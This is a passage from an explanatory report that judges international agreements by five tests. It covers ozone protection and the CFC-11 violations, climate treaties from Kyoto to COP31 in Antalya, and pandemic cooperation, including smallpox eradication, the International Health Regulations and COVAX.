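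DuPont had commercial reasons for changing its position. An environmental group had sued the EPA to make it regulate CFCs, so American companies expected limits at home and wanted their foreign competitors to face the same ones. CFCs brought in only about 2% of DuPont's revenue, and their replacements would be harder to make and so more profitable for a company with large laboratories. Once DuPont accepted limits, the treaty's opponents in Washington lost their strongest ally. European producers, which had done less research on substitutes, continued to resist, and their governments argued for weaker cuts.

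In 1987, substitutes for the difficult uses of CFCs were likely but not yet on sale. That prospect made the treaty possible, and the promised cuts gave companies a reason to finish developing the substitutes. Some turned out to be cheaper than anyone expected. Electronics makers had called CFCs essential for cleaning circuit boards, then found that they could use water, or a solder that needed no cleaning. The treaty therefore did much to bring substitutes to market, unlike the imaginary solvent convention, in which factories would have switched anyway.

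### The effect on the ozone layer

Members have phased out 99.5% of ozone-depleting substances, according to the Ozone Secretariat, the UN office that serves the treaty. The World Meteorological Organization's *Small and short-lived 2025 ozone hole confirms long-term recovery trend* reports that the amount of these substances in the Antarctic stratosphere peaked around 2000 and has since fallen by about a third relative to its level before the ozone hole. The decline is slow because CFCs stay in the air for decades.

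In 2009, Paul Newman of NASA and colleagues simulated a world without the protocol, assuming that production of CFCs and similar chemicals would have grown by 3% a year. By 2065, the simulated world had lost two-thirds of its ozone, and the summer sun in Washington could burn fair skin in about five minutes. Their scenario overstates what the treaty achieved, because governments would surely have acted long before then. In 2015, Martyn Chipperfield and colleagues looked at a shorter period and estimated that without the protocol the Antarctic hole would have been 40% larger by 2013. CFCs are also powerful greenhouse gases. IISD, a research institute that reports on environmental talks, cites an estimate that the protocol's original measures will avert up to 1°C of global warming by 2050.

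The size of the hole in any one year is a poor measure of progress. In 2025 it was among the smallest in decades, with a peak shortage of ozone more than 25% below the 1990–2010 average (WMO 2026), but in 2026 it was the seventh largest in 48 years. NOAA (2026), the American atmospheric agency, blames an unusually strong ring of winds around Antarctica. The hole averaged 25 million square kilometres that year, and Newman, quoted by NOAA, estimates that it would have been about 3.5 million larger if the air still held as much chlorine and bromine as in 2000.

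WMO and the UN Environment Programme (UNEP) sponsor a scientific assessment every four years. The 2022 assessment projected that ozone would return to its 1980 level by about 2066 over the Antarctic, 2045 over the Arctic and 2040 elsewhere, if countries kept to current policies. The full version of the next assessment is due at the end of this year, according to NOAA's *Scientific Assessment of Ozone Depletion* (2026).

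Scientists now expect the ozone layer to recover later than they once projected. One measure of recovery is when ozone-destroying chlorine and bromine return to their 1980 levels. The University of Maryland's *High Emissions from Feedstocks and Aged Equipment are Delaying Ozone Recovery* notes that scientists projected this for 2049 in their 2006 report and for 2066 in 2022. Better estimates of how long the chemicals survive account for part of the change, but leaks from old equipment and from feedstocks (chemicals that factories use up in making other products) account for more of it.

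The protocol exempts feedstocks because negotiators thought that only about 0.5% would escape and that their use would decline. Instead, their use rose by 163% between 2000 and 2024, and about 3.6% escapes (Reimann, Western and colleagues, *Continuing Industrial Emissions are Delaying the Recovery of the Stratospheric Ozone Layer*, 2026). At current rates, these emissions would delay recovery by about seven years, to around 2073 (Down To Earth, *Repair delayed*, 2026). The protocol allows them, so its members could comply fully and still not achieve its purpose.

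### The CFC-11 episode

The most serious known violation involved CFC-11, a gas that manufacturers used to make insulating foam. Every country was supposed to have stopped producing CFC-11 by 2010, and countries reported production close to zero. Old foam and refrigerators would keep leaking the gas, but a little less each year.

Scientists can check this by measuring the air. The atmosphere held roughly 5.5 million tonnes of CFC-11 in the early 2010s, and sunlight destroys about 105,000 tonnes a year. If the total falls by 50,000 tonnes in a year, people must have released 55,000 tonnes that year. If it falls by only 37,000, they must have released 68,000.

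In May 2018 Stephen Montzka of NOAA and colleagues reported that CFC-11 had been disappearing from the atmosphere much more slowly since 2012. They estimated that annual emissions had risen by about 13,000 tonnes, or 25%. Leaks from old products could not explain the increase, so somebody was probably making the gas again. The northern hemisphere's excess of CFC-11 over the southern hemisphere had grown, and air samples from Hawaii suggested that the source was in eastern Asia.

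Two groups then narrowed down the source. The Environmental Investigation Agency, a London campaign group, contacted Chinese foam makers, and 18 companies in ten provinces admitted that they used CFC-11, mostly because it was cheaper than the legal alternatives. In 2019 Matthew Rigby and colleagues combined measurements from South Korea and Japan with wind records to work out where the polluted air had come from. They found that emissions from eastern China had risen by about 7,000 tonnes a year, mainly around Shandong and Hebei provinces. That was at least 40–60% of the global increase. There were too few monitoring stations elsewhere to trace the rest.

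China inspected foam factories, seized illegal stocks and closed secret production sites. Global CFC-11 emissions fell by about 18,000 tonnes between 2018 and 2019, to about 52,000, roughly the level before the violations began. Emissions from eastern China fell by about 10,000 tonnes from their peak. But much of the illegal CFC-11 is still in the walls of buildings and refrigerators and will leak for decades.

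The protocol has no inspectors, but outsiders detected the violation and found where much of the CFC-11 came from, and the violation ended without their imposing any penalty. Luck partly explains why this went better than the case of the Soviet germ programme, which stayed hidden for almost 20 years. CFC-11 spreads around the world and has no natural source, and measuring it reveals no military secrets. The violators also seem to have been private companies rather than the government, so the government could stop them without giving up anything it valued.

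Detection still took about six years and depended on a few stations that happened to be downwind. WMO now warns that the ability to track the ozone layer's recovery is disappearing, according to Arete News' *Ozone recovery advances as the global monitoring network shrinks* (2026). When members met in Kigali, Rwanda, in November 2026, they discussed new stations in regions that have few, but could not agree.

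A similar puzzle already exists with HFC-23, an extremely strong greenhouse gas that factories also produce when they make a common refrigerant. The air contains much more of it than countries report releasing. Eastern and northern China may account for 20–50% of the gap, according to NRDC, an American environmental group. In November the members responded by encouraging one another to share data voluntarily.

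### The Kigali Amendment

Hydrofluorocarbons (HFCs) replaced CFCs in many products. They do not harm ozone but do warm the climate. In October 2016 members agreed in Kigali to reduce HFCs by 80–85%, rich countries by 2036 and the others by 2045 or 2047. The amendment reuses most of the original design, including the fund, the later deadlines for poorer countries and a ban on trading HFCs with countries that have not joined, which starts in 2033.

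By October 2026, 175 of the protocol's 198 members, including the United States, China and India, had ratified the amendment, and almost all had met their first targets. The Ozone Secretariat's *Kigali Amendment* (2026) reports that world production and consumption of HFCs peaked in 2023 and fell in 2024, and projects that the cuts will avoid up to 0.5°C of warming by 2100.

### Verdicts on the five tests

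The Montreal Protocol passes the first two tests easily. Every member of the United Nations has ratified it, including every country that made or used large amounts of CFCs.

It also passes the third, with some lapses. Rich countries ended nearly all their CFC use by 1996 and developing countries by 2010. Russia missed the 1996 deadline, as it had warned it would, and used foreign money to close its CFC factories by the end of 2000. Smugglers sold thousands of tonnes of CFCs in the United States in the mid-1990s, and manufacturers in China later used CFCs illegally to make foam.

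The protocol has the strongest claim of any agreement so far to pass the fourth test. Rich countries would have made some of the cuts without it, but probably more slowly, and the growth of refrigeration in China and India could have cancelled them out. The Vienna Convention alone would have failed the test because it required no cuts, though it gave the later talks a legal framework. It is too early to judge Kigali, because HFCs have only just begun to fall.

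The protocol also passes the fifth test after almost 38 years in force, but its members are becoming less generous. In November they gave the fund $695 million for 2027–29, almost half of it left over from earlier years. The Secretariat calls this adequate. The treaty's own expert panel had estimated a need of $1.28–1.75 billion, according to Refindustry's *ABRAVA tracks Montreal Protocol talks affecting Brazil’s HVACR sector* (2026). The Ozone Secretariat has warned that it could be unable to operate by 2031 if members pay only three-quarters of their dues.

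## Climate change

Protecting the climate, like protecting the ozone layer, depends on combined effort. Carbon dioxide and other greenhouse gases trap heat wherever people release them, so every country benefits when another cuts its emissions. When climate talks began in 1991, the Montreal Protocol was starting to work, and diplomats followed the same route, planning to write a framework convention without emission limits and then add a protocol that set them.

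### The 1992 convention and Kyoto

More than 180 countries signed the UN Framework Convention on Climate Change in or soon after 1992. Members promised to report their emissions and prevent "dangerous" interference with the climate, but accepted no binding limits, largely because the United States opposed them. The convention took effect in 1994. Its members meet every year at a Conference of the Parties, or COP.

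At the first COP, in Berlin in 1995, members agreed to negotiate limits for rich countries only. The Montreal Protocol on ozone, by contrast, gave developing countries later deadlines but did not exempt them. In July 1997 the US Senate voted 95–0 against joining any climate treaty that would seriously harm the American economy or that set no limits for developing countries in the same period. Sunstein (2007), in *Of Montreal and Kyoto*, points out that even the Montreal Protocol would have failed the Senate's condition on developing countries.

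The Kyoto Protocol followed in December 1997. Industrialised countries promised to cut their combined emissions to an average of about 5% below the 1990 level between 2008 and 2012. The targets were cuts of 8% for the European Union, 7% for the United States and 6% for Japan, while Australia, Iceland and Norway could increase their emissions. A country that emitted less than its limit could sell the difference to one that emitted more. The protocol set no limits for China and India, and it had no trade bans to push countries into joining.

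Some of the targets required little effort. Russia only had to keep its emissions at their 1990 level, and they had already fallen about 30% below that as its economy collapsed, so it had a large surplus of emission allowances to sell. Germany's emissions had fallen 10% after it absorbed East Germany. The United States faced the highest costs.

President Clinton's government signed the Kyoto Protocol in 1998 but never sent it to the Senate. President Bush rejected it in 2001 because it exempted China and India and, he said, would hurt the American economy. The protocol could take effect only if countries responsible for at least 55% of the industrialised world's 1990 carbon dioxide emissions ratified it. Once the United States had refused, that was impossible without Russia. Russia ratified in late 2004, and the protocol took effect in February 2005.

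Canada ratified the Kyoto Protocol with a target of cutting emissions 6% below the 1990 level, but by 2003 its emissions were 24% above that level. In December 2011 the Canadian government announced that it would leave, saying that it would otherwise have to spend about C$14 billion on other countries' permits. Under the protocol, a country that missed its target had to make up the shortfall in the next period, plus an extra 30%. But a country could escape this penalty by leaving, as Canada did, or by refusing a target for the next period.

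### What Kyoto offered the United States

Sunstein, a law professor, argues that the United States led on ozone and refused on climate for the same reason, which was its view of its own costs and benefits. The ozone treaty promised it a net gain of more than $3.5 trillion. For Kyoto, Sunstein uses estimates by the economists William Nordhaus and Joseph Boyer, in billions of 1990 dollars:

| | Benefits to the US | Costs to the US | Net benefit |
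|---|---|---|---|
| All members comply | 12 | 325 | −313 |
| Only the United States complies | 0 | 325 | −325 |

By these estimates, the United States would have lost from joining Kyoto even if every member had complied, so better enforcement would not have made joining worthwhile. This differs from a prisoner's dilemma, in which every country gains if all cooperate. The world as a whole would also have lost between about $120 billion and $240 billion. The benefits were small because Kyoto would have reduced warming by only 0.03°C by 2100. It left out the countries where emissions were growing fastest and required the others to bring their emissions only slightly below 1990 levels.

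The estimates were controversial even at the time. The estimated cost to the United States ranged from $91 billion if the whole world traded permits to $852 billion if nobody did. Clinton's advisers expected petrol to cost 4–6 cents more per gallon, while an industry-funded study predicted an increase of 65 cents and the loss of 2.4 million jobs. Sunstein considers the industry figures wildly inflated but thinks that perceived costs, rather than true ones, drove the decision.

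The ozone and climate figures are also not fully comparable, because the benefits depend heavily on the discount rate, the yearly percentage by which economists reduce the value of future gains. A benefit of $100 a century from now is worth $37 today at a rate of 1%, but only $2 at 4%. The EPA used a low rate for ozone, and Sunstein acknowledges that a lower rate would make the benefits of cutting greenhouse gases much larger. But the discount rate affects the costs far less, and they were about 15 times as high for Kyoto as for Montreal.

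Magraw (2008), an environmental lawyer, replied that Sunstein underestimated how many more activities cause climate change than ozone depletion, and how much more governments have to do about it. A few companies made CFCs, but power stations, vehicles, steelworks, farms and forest clearing all release greenhouse gases. This difference partly competes with Sunstein's explanation and partly explains why the costs were so high.

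Europe's behaviour supports Sunstein's account. Britain resisted limits on CFCs, which one of its largest companies exported, and later championed limits on greenhouse gases, which its economy was already meeting. It is harder to explain why countries such as Canada accepted costly targets. Sunstein suggests that some governments never expected the targets to bind them. Four years after he wrote this, Canada announced that it would leave the Kyoto Protocol.

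### Whether Kyoto lowered emissions

Sunstein also predicted, wrongly, that most of the EU countries then bound by the protocol would miss their targets. Igor Shishlov and colleagues (2016) found that all 36 countries that took full part in the first period complied, nine of them only by using permits from elsewhere. The 2008 recession and the surplus of permits in eastern Europe made compliance easier, so it is weak evidence that the protocol reduced emissions.

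Three studies have tried to measure the Kyoto Protocol's effect. Governments with falling emissions may have been more willing to accept targets, so the economists Aichele and Felbermayr used membership of the International Criminal Court to predict which countries would accept one. Membership suggests a willingness to join treaties but should not itself change emissions. They estimated that Kyoto reduced emissions within the committed countries by 7% but did not reduce those countries' carbon footprints, which include emissions from making the goods they import. Imports accounted for a larger share of the footprints, which suggests that some pollution had moved abroad.

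The other two studies compared each country with a weighted mix of other countries whose combined emissions had followed the same path before the Kyoto Protocol. If the country then emitted less than the mix, the protocol may be the reason. Maamoun (2019), in *The Kyoto protocol*, used a version of this method to estimate what industrialised countries would have emitted without the protocol. Their actual emissions were about 7% lower, according to Climate Foresight's *Yes, it was a success*. But Almer and Winkler, in *Analyzing the effectiveness of international environmental policies*, used a similar method on the major emitters with targets and found very little evidence of any reduction.

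Even the optimistic estimate is small on a world scale. Countries with Kyoto limits produced roughly a quarter of global emissions by 2010, so a 7% cut in their emissions would have lowered the global total by less than 2%, or about one year's growth at the time. If factories elsewhere increased output to replace the lost production, the effect was even smaller.

A second period ran from 2013 to 2020, but Japan, New Zealand and Russia took no new targets. The amendment that created it took effect on 31 December 2020, the day the period ended.

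### From limits to pledges

In December 2009, more than 100 heads of government went to Copenhagen to agree on a successor to Kyoto. Rich countries wanted China and India to accept emissions limits, and both refused. In the last hours, President Obama and the leaders of Brazil, China, India and South Africa wrote a short accord in which each country would list whatever target it chose. Several other governments objected, so the conference only "took note" of it. The conference produced no binding treaty, but the accord introduced the design that governments adopted six years later in Paris.

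The Paris Agreement of December 2015 set a common goal of keeping warming well below 2°C above the pre-industrial level and trying to limit it to 1.5°C. It leaves each country to decide its own contribution, in a cycle that works as follows:

1. Every five years, each member submits a pledge, which should be stronger than its last one.
2. It regularly reports its emissions and its progress, and outside experts review the reports.
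3. Every five years, members also take stock of how far their combined efforts fall short of the goal.

Members of the Paris Agreement must submit pledges, but they don't have to fulfil them. A committee follows up on missing reports but cannot punish anyone. This suited the United States, where a treaty with binding targets would have needed the Senate's approval. On the last day of negotiations, American lawyers noticed that the draft used "shall" in the clause on rich countries setting economy-wide targets, and the French hosts changed the word to "should".

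Supporters of the design wanted participation first and deeper cuts later. Todd Stern, the chief American negotiator, argued that governments would offer more if they knew others would scrutinise their pledges. Governments could also pledge more in each round as technology became cheaper, and a country that trusted the others to act might do more itself.

Critics predicted that countries would pledge what they already planned to do. No country's cuts were conditional on another's, so the temptation to free ride was as strong as before. The climate scientist James Hansen called the agreement "worthless words". In 2016 Barrett and Astrid Dannenberg published an experiment in which groups of people first pledged contributions to a common fund and then decided how much to pay. Players who knew the others would review their performance pledged more but paid hardly any more.

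### Emissions and projected warming

Global greenhouse gas emissions rose by an average of 1.7% a year from 1990 to 2015 and by 0.8% a year from 2016, according to Carbon Brief's *UNEP* (2026), an account of the UN Environment Programme's latest Emissions Gap Report. Emissions reached 58.4 billion tonnes in 2025, with other greenhouse gases converted to the amount of carbon dioxide that would cause the same warming. The table's 1990 and 2015 figures are estimates worked back from the 2025 total using those growth rates.

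| | 1990 | 2015 | Latest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Emissions (billion tonnes a year) | about 35 | about 54 | 58.4 |
| Warming by 2100 under current policies, Climate Action Tracker | – | 3.6°C | 2.6°C |
| Warming by 2100, UNEP | – | 3–3.5°C | 2.8°C |

The Climate Action Tracker is a research project that rates national policies. The figures used here for the tracker come from EconoTimes' *UNEP Says the World Can No Longer Avoid a 1.5°C Warming Overshoot* (2026). UNEP's 2015 figure comes from its own press release, reprinted in Tạp chí Môi trường's *New climate pledges only slightly lower dangerous global warming projections*. Projected warming has fallen by 1°C in the tracker's series but by only 0.2–0.7°C in UNEP's. Comparing the tracker's 2015 figure with UNEP's current one would give a fall of 0.8°C, which matches neither series.

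Most of the improvement came early. EconoTimes reports that progress has stalled since 2021. In 2025, UNEP lowered its projection of warming under current policies from 3.1°C to 2.8°C, but 0.1°C of that drop came from changes in method, according to PBL's *UNEP Emissions Gap report 2025* (2025).

Countries have not pledged enough to meet the Paris goal. If they kept their latest pledges in full, the world would still warm by 2.6°C, according to Al-Monitor's *World falling 'dangerously short' on climate action* (2026). A year earlier, UNEP's *Emissions Gap Report 2025, Key Messages* (2025) put that figure at 2.3–2.5°C. The 2026 report, excerpted in *UN Emissions Gap Report* (2026) on the environmental blog Desdemona Despair, estimates that the new pledges would cut emissions to 11–15% below the 2025 level by 2035. A good chance of staying below 2°C requires a 24% cut. According to the report,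 it is too late to avoid passing 1.5°C, though the world could return to that level by 2100 after a peak of 1.7–1.8°C.

### Treaties or cheaper technology

The Paris Agreement may not have caused all of the improvement. Between 2010 and 2023, the cost of electricity from large solar plants fell by about 90%, the cost of batteries fell by a similar proportion, and wind power also became much cheaper. UNEP notes that solar and wind have grown faster since Paris than even the most optimistic forecasts predicted. A government that builds solar plants because they are the cheapest source of power would probably have built them without a treaty, just as the factories in the solvent example switched to a substitute that was already on sale.

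But the fall in cost was itself largely a result of policy. The price of solar panels fell by about 97% between 1980 and 2012, and Goksin Kavlak, James McNerney and Jessika Trancik (2018) attributed roughly 60% of the fall to policies that enlarged the market, because larger sales paid for bigger factories and private research and gave manufacturers practical experience. For example, Germany passed a law in 2000 that guaranteed solar producers a high price for 20 years. German households paid for it through their electricity bills, and Chinese manufacturers expanded to meet the demand. Anyone in the world can now buy the cheaper panels, so the German subsidy was something like a single best effort, although Germany did not act entirely alone.

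It is less clear that international agreements caused those policies. Japan began a large solar programme in 1974 because of the oil crisis, and Germany passed its first law paying for renewable electricity in 1990, before the climate convention. China also wanted an export industry and cleaner air. Kyoto probably strengthened European support for renewables, since the EU needed a way to meet its target. Paris came too late to explain the steepest fall in panel prices, of about three-quarters between 2009 and 2014.

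Paris could still have encouraged governments to use the cheaper technology. Balkan Green Energy News' *By the end of the century, the planet will be 2.8°C warmer* (2025) reports UNEP's view that the agreement played a key role in lowering warming projections and promoting renewables. UNEP supports the Paris process, so it has an interest in crediting the agreement. It has better evidence that national policies work. According to EconoTimes, UNEP's 2026 report reviewed more than 220 evaluations and found that electricity policies cut emissions by 9%. This doesn't show how many governments would have adopted those policies without Paris.

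Comparing the United States with Germany gives a rough check on how much the climate agreements mattered. The United States never joined Kyoto and has repeatedly entered and left Paris, yet its emissions have fallen over the past decade as gas and renewables replaced coal. Germany, a committed member of both, has cut far more since 1990, though partly because East German industry collapsed. The agreements probably accounted for less than half of the improvement, mainly by giving governments targets that voters and courts could hold them to. Subsidies and industrial policy seem to have done more.

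### American withdrawals and the Antalya summit

President Trump announced in 2017 that the United States would leave the Paris Agreement, and the exit took effect in November 2020. The United States rejoined under President Biden three months later. Trump ordered a second withdrawal when he returned to office in January 2025, and it took effect a year later. In January 2026 he also ordered the United States to leave the 1992 climate convention, and that withdrawal takes effect a year after formal notice.

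UNEP estimated that the second American withdrawal from the Paris Agreement would add about 0.1°C to projected warming. The other members have stayed, and UNEP expected lower emissions elsewhere to outweigh the reversal of American policies, according to Carbon Brief's *UNEP* (2025). Critics of the agreement had expected free riding to spread more quickly. But the American absence has removed some of the pressure on other countries. COP30 in Brazil in 2025 was the first without an American delegation since 1992, according to C2ES, an American climate policy group.

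COP31, in Antalya, Turkey, ended on 22 November 2026, two days late, after members rejected its main political statement, the "Antalya pact". Carbon Brief's *COP31* (2026) reports that the EU, Britain and several vulnerable countries refused the pact because it contained no clear reference to reducing fossil fuels. A small group of countries had blocked such language, according to European Parliament Research's *COP31 climate change conference* (2026). Chatterjee and Kung (2026), in *'Antalya pact' at COP 31 collapses as EU brinkmanship derails decision*, blame the EU instead. They say it threatened to walk out, while many developing countries would have accepted the text despite its weakness on money.

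Both accounts describe the effect of requiring consensus. Members of the climate convention have never agreed on how to vote, so they need consensus to make decisions, and a few countries can block the rest. The ozone treaty, by contrast, allows decisions by a two-thirds vote.

Delegates agreed on 36 other agenda items, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *COP31 reaches agreement on 36 issues despite final pact deadlock* (2026), though Carbon Brief calls some of the main results limited or procedural. Outside the formal talks, around 80 countries adopted a goal of meeting 35% of the world's final energy use with electricity by 2035. The deadlock over the final pact leaves members' obligations under the Paris Agreement unchanged, but it suggests that they will struggle to strengthen the agreement together and that groups of willing countries may achieve more on their own.

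### Verdicts on the five tests

Governments signed the 1992 convention, Kyoto and Paris, so all three pass the first test. Copenhagen fails it if judged as an attempt at a binding treaty.

On the second test, the convention has been in force for all the key states, though the United States is leaving. Kyoto fails because the United States never ratified it and because it set no limits on emissions from China and India, which did ratify it. Paris passed in 2016, when all three had joined. Together they produce more than half of the world's yearly emissions, so Paris passes only in part without the United States.

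Compliance, the third test, is a poor measure of these agreements. Countries that remained in Kyoto met their targets, but some targets were easy, and Canada withdrew before it could miss its own. The Paris Agreement requires members to submit pledges and reports, but not to achieve the cuts they pledge. Only about two-thirds of countries have submitted a new pledge, more than a year and a half after the February 2025 deadline.

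The convention required too little to pass the fourth test by itself. Kyoto reduced world emissions by somewhere between nothing and about 2%, so it is doubtful that it passes. Paris probably passes, because it seems to have lowered emissions a little below what they would have been. But it falls far short of Barrett's stricter standard of the greatest net gain for the world.

Kyoto fails the fifth test because its limits ended in 2020 and nobody renewed them. The convention has been in force for 32 years and Paris for 10, but the withdrawal of the United States weakens both.

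Climate change is hard to classify as a success or a failure because progress is partial and takes decades. Emissions have risen by about two-thirds since 1990, and the world will miss the 1.5°C goal, at least for some decades. The Paris Agreement is therefore a failure if the test is whether governments achieved what they promised. It is probably a success if the test is whether the agreement reduced the harm at all, because it is estimated to lower warming by perhaps a few tenths of a degree by 2100.

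## Pandemics

Governments have fought epidemics by trying to eradicate particular diseases and by agreeing on rules for reporting and containing new outbreaks. (The Biological Weapons Convention covers the deliberate use of disease.) Eradication is a weakest-link good because it requires ending natural infection everywhere, after which even vaccination can stop.

### Smallpox

Smallpox killed about three in ten people who caught it. In 1958 Viktor Zhdanov, the Soviet deputy health minister, proposed to the World Health Assembly, the yearly meeting of the members of the World Health Organization (WHO), that the disease be eradicated. The Soviet Union had only recently returned to WHO after walking out in 1949, and it offered 25 million doses of vaccine a year. The assembly adopted the goal in 1959.

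The campaign went badly at first. WHO planned for every affected country to vaccinate 80% of its people. If each patient would infect five others when nobody is immune, then making four of those five immune leaves only one new infection per patient, and the number of cases stops growing. But vaccinators kept reaching the same schoolchildren and townspeople while missing migrants and remote villages. WHO also gave the work few staff and little money. In 1966 smallpox was still spreading in about 30 countries and infecting 10–15 million people a year.

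That May the assembly approved, by a margin of two votes, an intensified programme costing $2.4 million a year. The programme began in January 1967 under the American epidemiologist Donald Henderson, with a target of ten years.

Its most important change of method came from a shortage. In December 1966 William Foege, an American doctor in eastern Nigeria, did not have enough vaccine for everyone. He asked missionaries with radios to report cases, then vaccinated the people around each one. Smallpox disappeared from the area within about six months, although his team had vaccinated less than half the population. Other countries adopted the method, known as surveillance and containment or ring vaccination:

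1. Health workers searched for cases in markets, schools and homes, showing people a picture of the rash and later offering rewards for reports.
2. They isolated each patient, sometimes with a guard at the door.
3. They vaccinated the household, other contacts and the surrounding neighbourhood.
4. They traced where the patient had caught the disease, and watched the area until several weeks had passed without a new case.

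India had vaccinated people for more than a century without getting rid of smallpox. In 1974 it reported 188,000 cases, the most in two decades, and sent more than 100,000 workers from house to house. Its last locally acquired case was in May 1975.

Smallpox was unusually well suited to this method. Nearly everyone who caught it developed an obvious rash, and patients rarely infected anyone before they felt ill. Symptoms took about 12 days to appear, and vaccination could still protect a person for three or four days after exposure, so a team that found a case quickly could stop the virus from spreading further. No animal carried it. One dose protected people for years and left a scar, so workers could see who had not been vaccinated. Freeze-dried vaccine could survive a month in tropical heat, and a cheap two-pronged needle let workers vaccinate about four times as many people with each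 vial.

The United States and the Soviet Union cooperated throughout the smallpox eradication programme, even while they backed opposite sides in Vietnam. The Soviet Union gave more than a billion doses of vaccine, and the United States supplied much of the money and many of the specialists. Neither had to accept limits on anything it valued. Their cooperation had little effect on their arms rivalry, since the Soviet germ weapons programme was preparing smallpox for use in war during the same years.

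The intensified programme cost about $300 million, and the affected countries paid two-thirds of that. The United States had been spending about $150 million a year to keep out a disease last recorded there in 1949, so it recovered its contribution within months of stopping vaccination. Few international efforts have offered a rich country such a good return, yet the programme's budget came within two votes of being rejected.

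Ali Maow Maalin, a hospital cook in Somalia, was the last person to catch smallpox naturally. He fell ill in October 1977 and recovered. A medical photographer in Birmingham, England, died of smallpox in 1978 after the virus apparently escaped from a university laboratory. The World Health Assembly declared the disease eradicated in May 1980.

### Malaria, polio and other campaigns

Maalin later worked on Somalia's polio campaign and died of malaria in 2013. WHO's members had promised to eradicate both diseases.

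The malaria campaign began in 1955 and had far more money than the smallpox campaign. Teams sprayed the insecticide DDT on the inside walls of houses, where mosquitoes rest after biting, and treated patients with the drug chloroquine. They planned to stop once no infected people remained. Southern Europe, Taiwan and much of the Caribbean got rid of malaria. Ceylon, now Sri Lanka, reduced its cases from almost 3 million in 1946 to 17 in 1963, then cut back its spraying and had more than half a million in 1969. By then many mosquitoes were resistant to DDT, some parasites were resistant to chloroquine, and donors had lost patience. The campaign had also left out most of Africa south of the Sahara, where malaria was worst. In 1969 the assembly gave up worldwide eradication as an immediate goal. Malaria killed about 610,000 people in 2024.

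The polio campaign has come much closer to eradication. In 1988, when the virus was paralysing about 350,000 people a year, the World Health Assembly set out to eradicate it by 2000. Wild polio cases fell to 12 in 2023 but rose to 99 in 2024, all of them in Afghanistan and Pakistan. The campaign has cost more than $20 billion and now aims to finish in 2029.

Polio is harder to find than smallpox because only about one infection in 200 causes paralysis. By the time a doctor sees a paralysed child, some 200 people may have carried the virus, so it is too late to contain it by vaccinating the child's neighbours. The oral vaccine also contains a weakened live virus, which can spread where few people are immune and regain the ability to paralyse. These vaccine-derived strains now cause more cases than the wild virus.

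Politics has also hindered polio vaccination. Northern Nigerian states boycotted the vaccine in 2003, gunmen have killed vaccinators in Pakistan, and the Taliban have restricted house-to-house visits in Afghanistan. In 2011 Pakistanis learned that the CIA had used a sham hepatitis vaccination drive in its search for Osama bin Laden, which gave parents a new reason to distrust vaccinators.

Earlier campaigns against hookworm, yellow fever and yaws, a skin disease, also failed. Yellow fever could not be eradicated because monkeys carry it. Guinea worm is nearly gone, with 15 human cases in 2024, but dogs now carry it too. Of seven campaigns to eradicate a human disease worldwide, one succeeded, four failed and two are unfinished. The Rockefeller Foundation, a private charity, led the work on hookworm and yellow fever. Excluding those two campaigns, governments have succeeded in one of the three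 that have ended.

### The International Health Regulations

Governments rely on the International Health Regulations to deal with new diseases. The old version covered only cholera, plague and yellow fever. SARS, a deadly lung disease, appeared in late 2002, and China spent about three months playing it down. WHO's members then rewrote the regulations in 2005 to cover any dangerous outbreak. The new version took effect in 2007 and binds 196 states.

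Each state must maintain the laboratories and staff to detect outbreaks. It has 48 hours to assess a suspicious event, and another 24 to notify WHO if the event could become an international emergency. WHO can also act on news reports and ask a government to confirm them. Its director-general, after consulting experts, can declare an emergency and recommend what countries should do. A state that restricts travel or trade more than WHO recommends must give its scientific reasons.

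The regulations include no penalties, and WHO cannot send investigators without permission. By the original deadline of 2012, only about a fifth of countries said they had the required laboratories and staff.

Reporting an outbreak is expensive for the country that does it. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a government finds a new virus that has a 10% chance of causing a pandemic if it keeps quiet, and none if it reports at once. Reporting will cost the country $2 billion in lost trade and tourism. A pandemic would cost it $10 billion and the rest of the world $1 trillion. The country's expected loss from silence is $1 billion, less than the cost of reporting, so the government does better by keeping quiet, even though this exposes the rest of the world to an expected loss of $100 billion. Other countries could make reporting worthwhile by paying the government a little over $1 billion,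 or by promising not to cut off trade, but the regulations provide no compensation and the promise has proved worthless.

The West African Ebola outbreak, which killed more than 11,000 people, tested the regulations. It began in Guinea in December 2013, but nobody identified the virus until March 2014, mainly because local clinics could not test for it. WHO waited until August, after almost 1,000 deaths, to declare an emergency. About a quarter of its members restricted travel or trade more than it recommended.

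Chinese officials withheld information about COVID-19. On 31 December 2019, WHO learned of the outbreak in Wuhan from public notices and online reports. Chinese laboratories had sequenced the virus by the first days of January, but officials held the sequence back until a scientist in Shanghai released it without permission on 11 January. China did not confirm that the virus was spreading between people until 20 January. Even so, the world heard about COVID-19 roughly a month after the first known cases, compared with about three months for SARS. The regulations may have helped, though the internet probably helped more.

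Other governments ignored the rules as well. WHO advised against travel restrictions, but by April 2020 almost every country had them. New Zealand and Taiwan had few deaths in the first two years partly because they closed their borders early, so WHO's advice was probably wrong for them. But travel bans punish countries for reporting outbreaks. In November 2021 South Africa announced the Omicron variant within days of finding it, and dozens of countries promptly stopped flights from southern Africa, although the variant was already spreading elsewhere.

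Eighty countries and customs territories had restricted exports of masks, medicines or other medical goods by late April 2020, according to the World Trade Organization.

### COVAX

WHO and two vaccine funds, Gavi and CEPI, set up COVAX in April 2020 to buy COVID-19 vaccines for the whole world and share them out. About 190 countries had joined by the end of 2020 (Ortiz-Millán, 2024, *Ethical and Practical Considerations for an Agreement to Ensure Equitable Vaccine Access*). COVAX aimed to deliver 2 billion doses by the end of 2021 but delivered a little over 900 million by then, and nearly 2 billion by the time it closed at the end of 2023.

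Joining COVAX did not stop rich countries from buying vaccines for themselves. The researchers Anthony So and Joshua Woo found that by November 2020, countries with 14% of the world's people had reserved just over half of the doses of the leading vaccines. COVAX was still raising money and had to wait behind them. It also relied heavily on one Indian manufacturer, and India stopped most exports in spring 2021 during its own wave of infections.

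Ortiz-Millán reports that in 2021 COVID-19 vaccine coverage reached around 75% in high-income countries and 2% in low-income ones. By April 2024, 70.6% of the world's people had received at least one dose, compared with 32.7% in low-income countries. Hoarding only partly explains the low figure, since by 2022 COVAX had more doses than many countries could store or wanted to use. Gavi estimates that COVAX prevented 2.7 million deaths in poorer countries. Earlier deliveries would have saved more lives, because most people had already caught the virus by the time supplies became plentiful.

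### The Pandemic Agreement

In December 2021, WHO's members decided to negotiate a treaty on pandemics. They missed their first deadline, in May 2024. The United States stopped taking part after President Trump returned to office in January 2025. Some observers thought its absence made the other countries more willing to compromise, according to *The Pandemic Agreement is Adopted* (Greenup and Morich, 2025). The last dispute was over whether countries could force companies to share manufacturing know-how. Negotiators settled it with a footnote that defines "mutually agreed" transfers as those the parties undertake willingly.

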